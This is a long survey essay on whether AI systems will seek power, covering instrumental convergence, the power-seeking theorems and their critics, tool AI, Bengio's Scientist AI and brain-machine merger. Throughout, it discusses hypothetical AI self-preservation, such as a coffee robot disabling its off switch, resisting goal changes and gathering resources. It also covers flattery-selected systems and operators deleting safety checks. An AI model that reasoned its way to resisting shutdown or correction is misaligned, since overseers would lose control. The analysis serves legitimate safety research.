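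In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) explains how natural selection gave living things wants. A living thing has to keep taking in energy and materials and expelling waste, or it falls apart. Evolution therefore equipped organisms with internal stand-ins for natural selection, which Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls *vicarious selectors*. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Pain makes it pull back from thorns, and the ability to imagine that pain keeps it out of the bush. On Heylighen's account, human feelings about fairness or beauty build on mechanisms like these, which evolved over billions of years, work separately and often conflict.

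Machines have undergone a different kind of selection. Developers keep the systems that users find useful, and training speeds this up by strengthening the responses that people approve of. Heylighen argues that this favours systems that please their users, even to the point of flattery. This selection gives the systems no reason to care about their own survival. An AI system stops if the electricity fails, but the data centre maintains the supply, so it plays no part in the system's decisions.

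The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between countries will act as natural selection on AI, and that selfish systems will tend to spread. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the process looks more like the domestication of animals, since companies can select docile machines as breeders selected docile dogs. They conceded, however, that AI systems could evolve the drives that people fear if the systems began to reproduce without human supervision.

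Heylighen makes the same exception. Systems that copied themselves with variations, and needed electricity to do it, might come to compete with people for it. The exception is large because copying software is much easier than raising a child. The argument from biology therefore holds only while people decide which systems get copied.

The argument also leaves out the possibility that a machine might acquire something like a human drive by imitation, without going through the process that gave it to humans. Heylighen holds that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, since authors mostly recommend conduct that their readers will accept. But books also contain a great deal about ambition, revenge and war, and a system that can learn kindness from books can presumably learn those as well.

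### Whether only organisms can have goals

Some theorists go further and deny that a computer program can have goals at all. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli, the biologist Johannes Jaeger and the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman argued that goals arise from self-maintenance. An organism constantly rebuilds the parts that do the rebuilding, a process biologists call *autopoiesis*, or self-production. It dies if this process stops, so some events are good for it and others bad, and it acts on its own behalf. On this view, a program has nothing at stake, and what observers call its goal is a target that somebody else set.

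Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also argued that algorithms lack an ability that organisms have. Nobody can list in advance all the uses of an object, since they depend on who needs it and for what. A screwdriver, for example, can also open a tin of paint or wedge a window. On this view, organisms keep discovering such uses, while an algorithm can only search possibilities that its designers or its data have fixed. If that is right, it supports a capability wall much like the one Landgrebe and Smith defend, and the same evidence about what machines can do is relevant to both arguments.

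The appeal to self-maintenance is weaker than it seems as an argument about goals, because a system can pursue an outcome without having a stake in it, as a heat-seeking missile pursues a plane. The possibility of eclipse depends on whether a system chooses actions for their effect on some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. Heylighen, who shares the organism-based view, calls AI *allotelic*, meaning that its goals come from outside, but he grants that it can form its own goals in the service of the one its user gave it. The main reply to the argument from biology requires only that AI can form such goals.

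### Why a task might be enough

The reply to LeCun and Zador starts from a premise they also accept. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that a mind's intelligence does not determine its goals. LeCun and Zador make a similar claim when they write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", and they find this reassuring because people will set the goals. Bostrom worried that if intelligence does not bring good goals with it, a brilliant machine could devote itself to making paperclips and have no reason to stop.

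Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. The reply depends mainly on instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources unless it was carefully designed.

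1. The machine has some goal, which may be entirely ordinary.
2. It can predict the results of events, including its own shutdown or a change to its goal.
3. For most goals, success is likelier if the machine keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources and ability.
4. A machine that chooses actions for their effect on its goal therefore has a reason to secure all of these.

No step in the argument assumes a will to power, and the goals don't have to clash with human ones. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival. In it, she imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both. But if either project could fail for lack of energy, the two people would compete for it.

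Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a 2019 online debate with LeCun and Zador that a machine could have reason to prevent people from switching it off even if it had no fear of death. His example was a robot whose only reward is 1 for delivering a coffee. If there is a 2 percent chance that a person will switch it off on the way, leaving the person alone has an expected value of 0.98. If the robot can first disable the switch without losing any reward, the expected value rises to 1. The best plan therefore includes disabling the switch, even though the robot would have no reason to resist being switched off after delivering the coffee.

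LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to stay on after the delivery, and that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a penalty above 0.02 for interfering with the switch is enough to make the robot leave it alone. But the penalty must be larger when the robot thinks shutdown is more likely. If it expects shutdown with 90 percent probability, it will interfere unless the penalty exceeds 0.9. The designers also have to penalize every other way of getting around the switch, including ways they have not thought of.

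Heylighen rejects the idea that a machine would work out its actions from a single fixed goal. No agent can examine every consequence of every action. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. People cope by using their values to judge what is relevant, and language models cope because they have learned from human writing which next steps are plausible. He concludes that intelligence and values are inseparable, so orthogonality does not apply to such systems. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would be overwhelmed by possibilities long before it had removed every obstacle, from termites to sunspots.

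Chess programs are an awkward example for Heylighen because they pursue one goal, look at a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and beat every human player. They identify which moves are relevant to winning without having any wider set of values. Heylighen could correctly reply that chess is a closed world and that open-ended aims are much harder. But to be dangerous, a machine would only have to deal with the likely obstacles, not every conceivable one.

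His argument is stronger for systems that mainly predict text. A language model asked for a paperclip factory will not propose human flesh as raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. But later training on scored tasks weakens this protection, because a step can raise the score even if no human author would have thought of it.

### The power-seeking theorems

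Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove part of Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To illustrate the idea, suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one end state, or stay on and reach any of three others. Its preferences depend only on the end state, and nobody knows how it ranks the four. If all 24 possible rankings are equally likely, shutdown comes first in 6 and one of the other states in 18, so staying on is best in three cases out of four.

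The machine in this example has no aversion to being off, which ranks first as often as any other single end state. It usually stays on because most of the end states it might prefer require staying on. If staying on led to 99 end states and shutting down led to one, staying on would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

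POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the agent's present state s, and V* is the most reward it can collect from then on, including R(s). The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the present state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to any of three others and stay there has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

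The theorems hold even if some rankings are more likely than others. Any reward function can be varied by shuffling its rewards among the states. If one choice leads to a copy of everything another offers, and more, it is optimal under at least as many of all the possible shuffles as the other. For an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score.

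Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their proofs cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, while trained systems are seldom optimal, even superhuman ones. They only conjectured, by extrapolating from the theorems, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also noted that designers try to specify good rewards, so no one should expect rewards to be shuffled arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, later extended the results to non-optimal decision procedures, provided that small changes could point them at different outcomes.

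### What the critics found missing

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that writers tend to run together. The first is that power would help many agents reach their goals, the second is that many agents will pursue it, and the third is that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Only the third supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the other two. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

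For the same reason, Thorstad argues, ordinary misalignment is not enough to support the argument. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires systems that care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or that value something else so much that it outweighs everything. Thorstad thinks language models' grasp of ordinary morality makes such extreme errors less likely than the older examples suggest. However, a system can understand a moral rule without acting on it, and how today's systems behave when a rule stands in their way has to be tested by experiment.

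Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. A state may seek power without wiping out every competitor, since it may place at least a modest value on the people who live elsewhere. Like the penalty in the coffee example, that value only has to outweigh the gain. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states have often valued foreigners less than land.

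Thorstad also objects to the counting in the theorems. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the machine does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If the network has enough states, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is usually the machine's best option. In the small example, if there were ten versions of being off and three ways of staying on, staying on would be best in only 3 cases out of 13. If machines behaved like that, designers could solve the shutdown problem by adding more harmless states. If a clever machine would instead see that all ten versions amount to the same thing, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

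A defender can answer that two states should count separately only if a goal might concern the difference between them, and that the world outside Dreamland contains far more such differences. That seems right, but it assumes something about which goals are likely, and the theorems were attractive because they appeared to need no such assumption.

His last objection is that a machine acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If it ranks the off state first, it will switch off, even though 18 of the 24 rankings would have kept it on. The count matters only if training could easily have produced one of those other rankings, and a company that rewards its systems for accepting shutdown is not choosing rankings at random. The theorem doesn't address whether that training works.

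Gallow grants Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligent agent's desires come at random from the space of all possible desires. He calls this agent Sia and uses decision theory to work out which of her choices become more likely than chance. He finds that Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her present desires and options that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

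The bias against chance comes from averaging. Say Sia has three options, one with a certain outcome and two that are lotteries over thousands of outcomes. Since her desires are random, the value of each lottery is an average of thousands of random numbers and lands near the middle of the range. The certain outcome could fall anywhere. It therefore turns out best about half the time, when an unbiased choice among three would favour it only a third of the time. (It also turns out worst about half the time, but Sia does not choose it then.)

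The bias towards later choices resembles what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her. Whether power is worth pursuing depends on what she would have to give up for it, which depends on what else she wants. In a comment on a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow added that two of his biases conflict here, because plans for seeking power open up more choices but also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

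*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts that the claim predicts much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options carries more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This exception is troubling because people would then learn little from testing weaker machines about how one strong enough to gain control easily would behave.

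Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational machine would protect its goals. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require it to. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. Before an agent drops its goal, it may be doing everything the goal requires, and afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it is never irrational in this sense. The argument seems sound as an account of irrationality, but it is less reassuring about a machine that plans ahead. A machine with the goal of delivering coffee tomorrow can predict today that the delivery depends on its keeping that goal. Gallow's results also favour Bostrom on goal preservation.

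### Whether coherence turns a system into a goal-seeker

All these arguments depend on the machine ranking outcomes and choosing accordingly. *Coherence arguments* are meant to show that capable machines will end up choosing this way however they start out, because any other way of choosing wastes resources.

Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Someone could exploit this agent through a series of trades. Starting with an apple, it pays a penny to swap for a pear, pays another to swap the pear for an orange, and trades the orange for a banana for free. It then pays a third penny to get an apple back, leaving it where it started but three pence poorer. Economists call this a money pump. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy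 a few consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single numerical score, its *utility function*. Omohundro inferred that a system able to modify itself would repair its inconsistent preferences and come to maximize expected utility.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, argued that coherence does not imply that a machine wants anything outside itself, let alone control. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches is perfectly coherent if its utility function gives the top score to histories of the world in which it twitches in exactly that way. To conclude that a machine will have dangerous goals, one must also assume that its utility depends on something like the number of paperclips in the world, and that assumption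 is the point in dispute.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different problem in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing a utility function. An agent may have no preference between two options without regarding them as equal. For example, someone who can't rank two careers may still be unable to rank them after a small pay rise in one. Such an agent does not maximize any single utility function, but it can avoid money pumps (series of trades that leave it worse off) by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

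Grace replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that if a system already has some tendency to pursue outcomes and can notice its own inconsistencies, it has a reason to remove them, and doing so may make it pursue those outcomes more consistently. By 2022 she had doubts about where that force leads. The fruit-trading agent might notice that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, and decide to value them equally, but its preferences would still be circular. A muddled system that uses its own muddled judgment to repair itself won't necessarily end up maximizing anything sensible.

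She also described systems on which the force might not act at all. A household robot could run on a vast number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, and keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to do so. Grace calls such machines *weak pseudo-agents*. They bring about an outcome fairly reliably but do not take every opportunity to secure it. She suggests that buyers may prefer them, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests by surprising means. But buyers also want systems that need less supervision, and a machine that can overcome an unexpected obstacle on a long task already differs from one that runs on fixed responses.

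### What each side has established

The argument from biology shows that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to rule. Anyone who expects a machine to have that wish has to explain how it got there, whether by imitation of human writing, unsupervised copying or some accident of training. But a machine without that wish could still come into conflict with people over an ordinary task, and the evidence from elephants and hormones has no bearing on that possibility.

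Omohundro and Bostrom have shown that a machine has a reason to prevent its own shutdown if it pursues an open-ended goal, can see the shutdown coming and gives little weight to anything else. Neither they nor Turner and colleagues have shown that developers will build such machines or that training tends to produce them. The critics have weakened the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but their arguments do not make catastrophe improbable, since Thorstad and Gallow do not rule out a mind with extreme goals. Gallow expects the answer to come from "more careful empirical work" on the systems people actually build.

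## Capable systems designed to pursue no goals

Omohundro's argument applies to machines that choose actions for their effect on a goal. A developer could therefore try to build a highly capable machine that does not choose actions this way. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought software normally worked like this already. By 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought developers would have to replace their whole training method to build such a machine.

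### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished tools from agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

In Karnofsky's account, agents and tools both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. The tool isn't instructed to maximize anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user, though it might misinterpret a question. He thought people should expect general AI to work this way by default, since nearly all existing software could work this way.

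His argument depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the action, but in a language model, training produces both the search for an answer and the way of presenting it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern relays a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a tool's summary might omit the very drawback people care about. Gwern adds that users check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

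### Bounded services

Karnofsky had one general tool in mind, but the engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that nobody needs to build a single general mind of any kind. He expected developers to produce many AI services, each performing a task. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, whereas a general agent pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited period.

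To find a new medicine, for example, a company might use one service to search the literature, another to design molecules and another to predict side effects, while its staff decided which molecules to test. If no existing service could do some part of the work, the company could use a service that develops new ones. The collection is general because it can add services in this way. Services could also automate AI research, so Drexler's model allows for an intelligence explosion without any agent that rewrites itself.

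Drexler proposed a remedy for manipulative advice. If developers score an AI adviser on what happens after it gives advice, it can raise its score by steering the client. They could instead score its forecasts of what would happen if the client took each option, so that the client's actual decision would not affect the score. He conceded that competition might still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

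*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Looking back in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like language models. Both judgments have some merit. Companies sell AI for particular jobs, but the same model may do all of them. Its limits are then the tasks and permissions that a company sets, which the company can change quickly.

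It is also unclear whether a system made of bounded parts would itself be bounded. A firm full of people with narrow jobs can pursue profit relentlessly, and a set of narrow AI services might pursue a goal just as relentlessly. Drexler himself thought that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio thinks that training a model to imitate people and then to produce responses they approve of can give it goals nobody intended. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors propose instead a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no preferences about what happens.

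Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the full design. Its core is a neural network called the Predictor, which receives a statement y and a context x and returns a probability. The right answer, on this design, is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

where D is the training data and P₀ is the *prior*, a starting set of probabilities that favours simpler explanations. Nobody can compute this exactly for questions of any interest, so training only pushes the Predictor towards it. The penalty reaches zero when every estimate matches.

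The design's most important rule is that developers may not reward the Predictor, or prefer one version of it to another, because its answers led to better results. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. Developers may still teach the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. Without such a rule, a system scored on whether its published forecasts came true could improve its score by making the world easier to predict. The Predictor instead learns from a fixed set of data, which its answers cannot change.

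### One question from start to finish

Suppose a health agency asks whether a drug damages the liver. The example and its numbers are illustrative, but the steps follow the published design.

Before training, software rewrites every source as a statement that is either true or false, a step Bengio and colleagues call *epistemic contextualization*. A drug maker's press release becomes "the company stated in 2024 that the drug is safe", which is true whether or not the drug is safe. Enzyme levels from patients' blood tests enter the data as plain facts. The rewriting should let the Predictor learn from what people say without learning to talk as they do.

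The agency then asks about the statement "the drug damages the liver", not about what a doctor would say. Suppose the prior probability that the statement is true is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The company would call a harmless drug safe every time and a harmful one safe 90 percent of the time, so its press release calling the drug safe multiplies the odds by only 0.9. The blood results are ten times as likely if the drug is harmful, which multiplies the odds by 10 and brings them to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. A model that imitated the articles about the drug might have repeated the company's claim.

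The network can produce an estimate like this in a single pass. For a more careful answer, a component called the Explainer generates statements that might explain the evidence, such as "the patients in the study drank heavily". The Predictor assigns this statement a probability of 40 percent. It estimates the chance that the drug is harmful at 20 percent if the statement is true and 60 percent if it is false. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44, so the agency receives an answer of 44 percent and the reasoning behind it.

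Before the answer goes out, ordinary code called the *scaffold* runs a safety check. It asks the Predictor for the probability of some harm that the designers have specified, first if the system releases the answer (p₁) and then if it withholds it (p₀), and calculates

Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ reaches a set threshold. If the harm is a mass poisoning, the answer about the liver probably doesn't change the probability of a poisoning, so Δ is zero. Instructions for making the drug deadlier might raise that probability from one in a million to two in a million. Δ is then about 0.69, and a threshold of 0.5 would block them. The check can also cover an agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch.

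Some answers change what they describe. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that ruins it, while a reassuring forecast may keep it open, so both could prove accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) locates this problem in the scaffold rather than the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to choose by explicit rules that people can audit. But choosing between the two forecasts means choosing whether the bank survives, so somebody's preferences have to enter the system there.

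### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in funding and over a dozen researchers. The organization hopes to speed up scientific discovery, supervise AI agents and improve understanding of the risks.

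LawZero announced its formal safety case in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Later that month, LawZero (2026) reported that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale.

The published design is still mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates claims from facts must do but give no finished algorithm for it. They argue that the Predictor could match the predictive power of ordinary language models but acknowledge that they have not verified this by experiment.

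### Whether agents will outcompete tools

Gwern doubts that people would stick with tools even if tools were safer. A person who has to approve every step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If human decisions take up a share h of the total time, even infinitely fast software can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/h. A trading firm whose overseer accounts for half the delay can therefore at most double its trading speed. Gwern also saw signs that heavy workloads were leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve decisions without properly reviewing them.

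He argues that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, or how long to think about a problem, gets more out of the same resources. And because an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

But many of the choices Gwern counts as actions happen inside the computer and need no preference about the outside world. Language models already give more weight to the most relevant parts of a text, and a Scientist AI could do the same. Not learning from the results of its own actions would be a greater disadvantage. Karnofsky answered that a tool can recommend collecting more data and explain why, which is slower but keeps people in charge.

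Drexler replied that human oversight need not be a bottleneck, because people can guide and monitor AI research without taking part in each step. He also thought competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. That argument seems more convincing for a board of directors than for a trading desk, where decisions are too quick for anyone to review.

Developers have so far behaved much as Gwern predicted. In 2025 TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees for practically any job. The coding company Replit already had an agent in use. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that Bengio acknowledged in January 2026 that most leading laboratories still favoured agents, under pressure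 to earn quick returns and cut costs. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* argues that AI systems will not remain tools and adds that users want agents.

This is good evidence of what companies build when nothing stops them, but weaker evidence of whether agents are worth more to buyers. Agents still fail often, according to the AI Index, and buyers have had no Scientist AI of similar ability to compare them with.

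### A predictor in a loop

Anyone who has a good Predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program. The program lists possible actions, picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(G | s, do(a))

and carries it out. Q is the Predictor's estimate, G is the goal, s is the present situation, and do(a) means that the system takes the action itself. The program then observes the result and starts again. Karnofsky's tool and his agent differ by just this step of carrying out the action.

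A user might turn a tool into an agent on the tool's own advice. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan within their means, those means include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build agents around the Predictor, but their guarantees do not cover such systems. They see an advantage in keeping any goal in code that people can read, rather than among billions of learned numbers, and in applying the safety check to each action. This would be an improvement for a careful developer. But a loop that always picks the action that makes goal G most likely still has an instrumental reason to avoid interruption, and an operator who finds the safety check inconvenient can delete it.

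### Goals inside the predictor

A goal might also arise inside the Predictor without anyone adding a loop. To predict people well, a network has to model their plans, and it could use the same machinery to make its own plans. Gwern thought this was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could play the part of an agent despite being trained only to predict text.

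Contextualization should make such imitation less likely, since the Predictor learns that a person wrote a threat and does not practise writing threats. For goals that arise in some other way, Bengio and colleagues offer a theorem:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the safety check, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice.

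Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users before the chatbot severely harmed them all. If 1 percent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

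Bengio and colleagues offer that number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. A hidden goal would make them depend on one another, since a Predictor that consistently underrated one kind of harm would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues answer that nothing in training rewards such a pattern, and that broad errors on safety questions would increase the training error. That is plausible but unproven. Experiments could show that R is too large for a particular design, but could not by themselves establish that it is small enough. The network might also hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, which the Explainer would fail to reveal.

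### What adoption would require

A developer that adopted the Scientist AI could not try out several Predictors and keep the one that does best with customers, as software companies often do with their products. Consequence invariance rules this out, along with training Predictors on users' approval. The developer would also have to convert its data and train a new model from scratch, because the design does not start from an existing language model.

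Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so the new model would also have to match the best agents in order to supervise them. He hopes a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at that scale. Supervision may be the easiest use to sell, since customers could keep their agents. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls, so that the failure of one safeguard does not defeat the rest.

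States would probably have to act to replace agents altogether, since a company that gave them up alone could lose customers to its rivals. Karnofsky took a similar view of developers who might build agents to gain power, and his remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting tools, but predicts that people will build agents anyway. It also raises the possibility of speeding up the development of agents instead, so that they arrive before planning tools are good enough to make them much more dangerous.

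Rules that applied only to training models would not cover the short program that turns a Predictor into an agent. Regulators would also have to control what companies connect their models to, such as bank accounts, laboratories and other computers, and rival states would need similar rules. Bengio wants to go further and have companies, governments and laboratory staff stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

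## The case that humans and machines will merge

People who expect a merger can accept the first two premises of the argument that AI will overtake biological intelligence. They reject only the third, that machines will be separate from humans.

### What Kurzweil, Musk and Altman argue

Kurzweil's argument starts from the falling price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that during the 2030s tiny robots will travel through the bloodstream into the brain and connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to remote computers. People would experience the extra capacity as their own thinking. He compares this expansion to the growth of the neocortex in human ancestors, which made language and art possible. R&D World quotes his forecast that intelligence will "expand a millionfold" by 2045.

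Kurzweil's forecast is a problem for anyone who hopes merger will keep humans in the lead. If the merged mind grows a millionfold and the brain stays as it is, the brain contributes about one part in a million. He accepts that the non-biological part will predominate but still regards the result as human.

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 for more defensive reasons. In *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), an essay by the blogger Tim Urban, Musk warned that people who did not merge with AI would end up like its house cats. He thought phones and computers already served as an extra layer of the mind, held back by a slow connection. At a company event in 2020, he said he wanted the combined will of the people of Earth to control the future.

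Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, in his account, humans would serve as a "biological bootloader", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

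Altman believed the merger had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. But he also wrote that he found the algorithms very hard to resist, which sounds more like losing control to a machine than joining one. Hudson (2017) replied that the merger had not started and that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people with them.

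Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced its first funding in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the lab's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that he had come to think a device for doing this was as important as human-level AI, because it would let people use AI to understand and imagine more (*OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*).

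### A forecast and a promise

These arguments rest on two claims, that people will merge with machines and that machines could not displace them afterward. The looser the merger, the easier it is to predict, but the less it protects people from being displaced. Altman allowed that a merger might only mean that everyone becomes close friends with a chatbot. That kind of merger is easy to predict, but the person and the chatbot remain separate, and a company can alter the chatbot overnight. A single mind with a single set of aims would contain no rival, but nobody has built one.

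Companies could go on building machines with no human part, so even a close merger would protect people only if merged minds could compete with those machines. Connecting minds also doesn't give them shared aims. Humans have the same kind of brain and still fight wars. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes the more modest claim that it is hard to see how humans will keep their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion with machines. If that is right, humans would need to merge with machines to stay in control, but merging might still not be enough.

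### Implanted electrodes

An electrode placed close enough to neurons can pick up their electrical pulses. A program called a decoder learns which pattern of pulses accompanies which attempted movement, then turns new patterns into cursor movements or letters. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes how this works for speech in a trial by the company Paradromics. When the first participant, a 68-year-old woman with a motor neuron disease, tries to say a word, her brain sends commands to muscles that can no longer carry them out clearly. The decoder identifies the separate sounds from those commands, and other software assembles them into words and sentences.

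| Device | Where the electrodes sit | Electrodes | People | Basis for the number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | On threads in the brain's movement area | 1,024 | More than 30 | Company statement, November 2026 |
| Synchron Stentrode, first version | In a vein beside the movement area | 16 | 10 | Peer-reviewed study of four; press report for the total |
| Precision Layer 7 | On a film laid over the brain's surface | 1,024 | 37, for short periods | Company statement, April 2025 |
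| Paradromics Connexus | In the speech area | More than 400 | First trial participant | Press report |

In *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Will Biederman, who designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants, says only around one hundred people have received implanted interfaces.

The best peer-reviewed results come from BrainGate, a long-running academic trial. Card and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, could speak through a computer at about 32 words a minute. He had 256 electrodes in his brain, and the system got 97.5 percent of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the man, Casey Harrell, could talk for twelve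 hours at a stretch. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another study, in which two participants typed by attempting to move their fingers on an imagined keyboard. One reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong.

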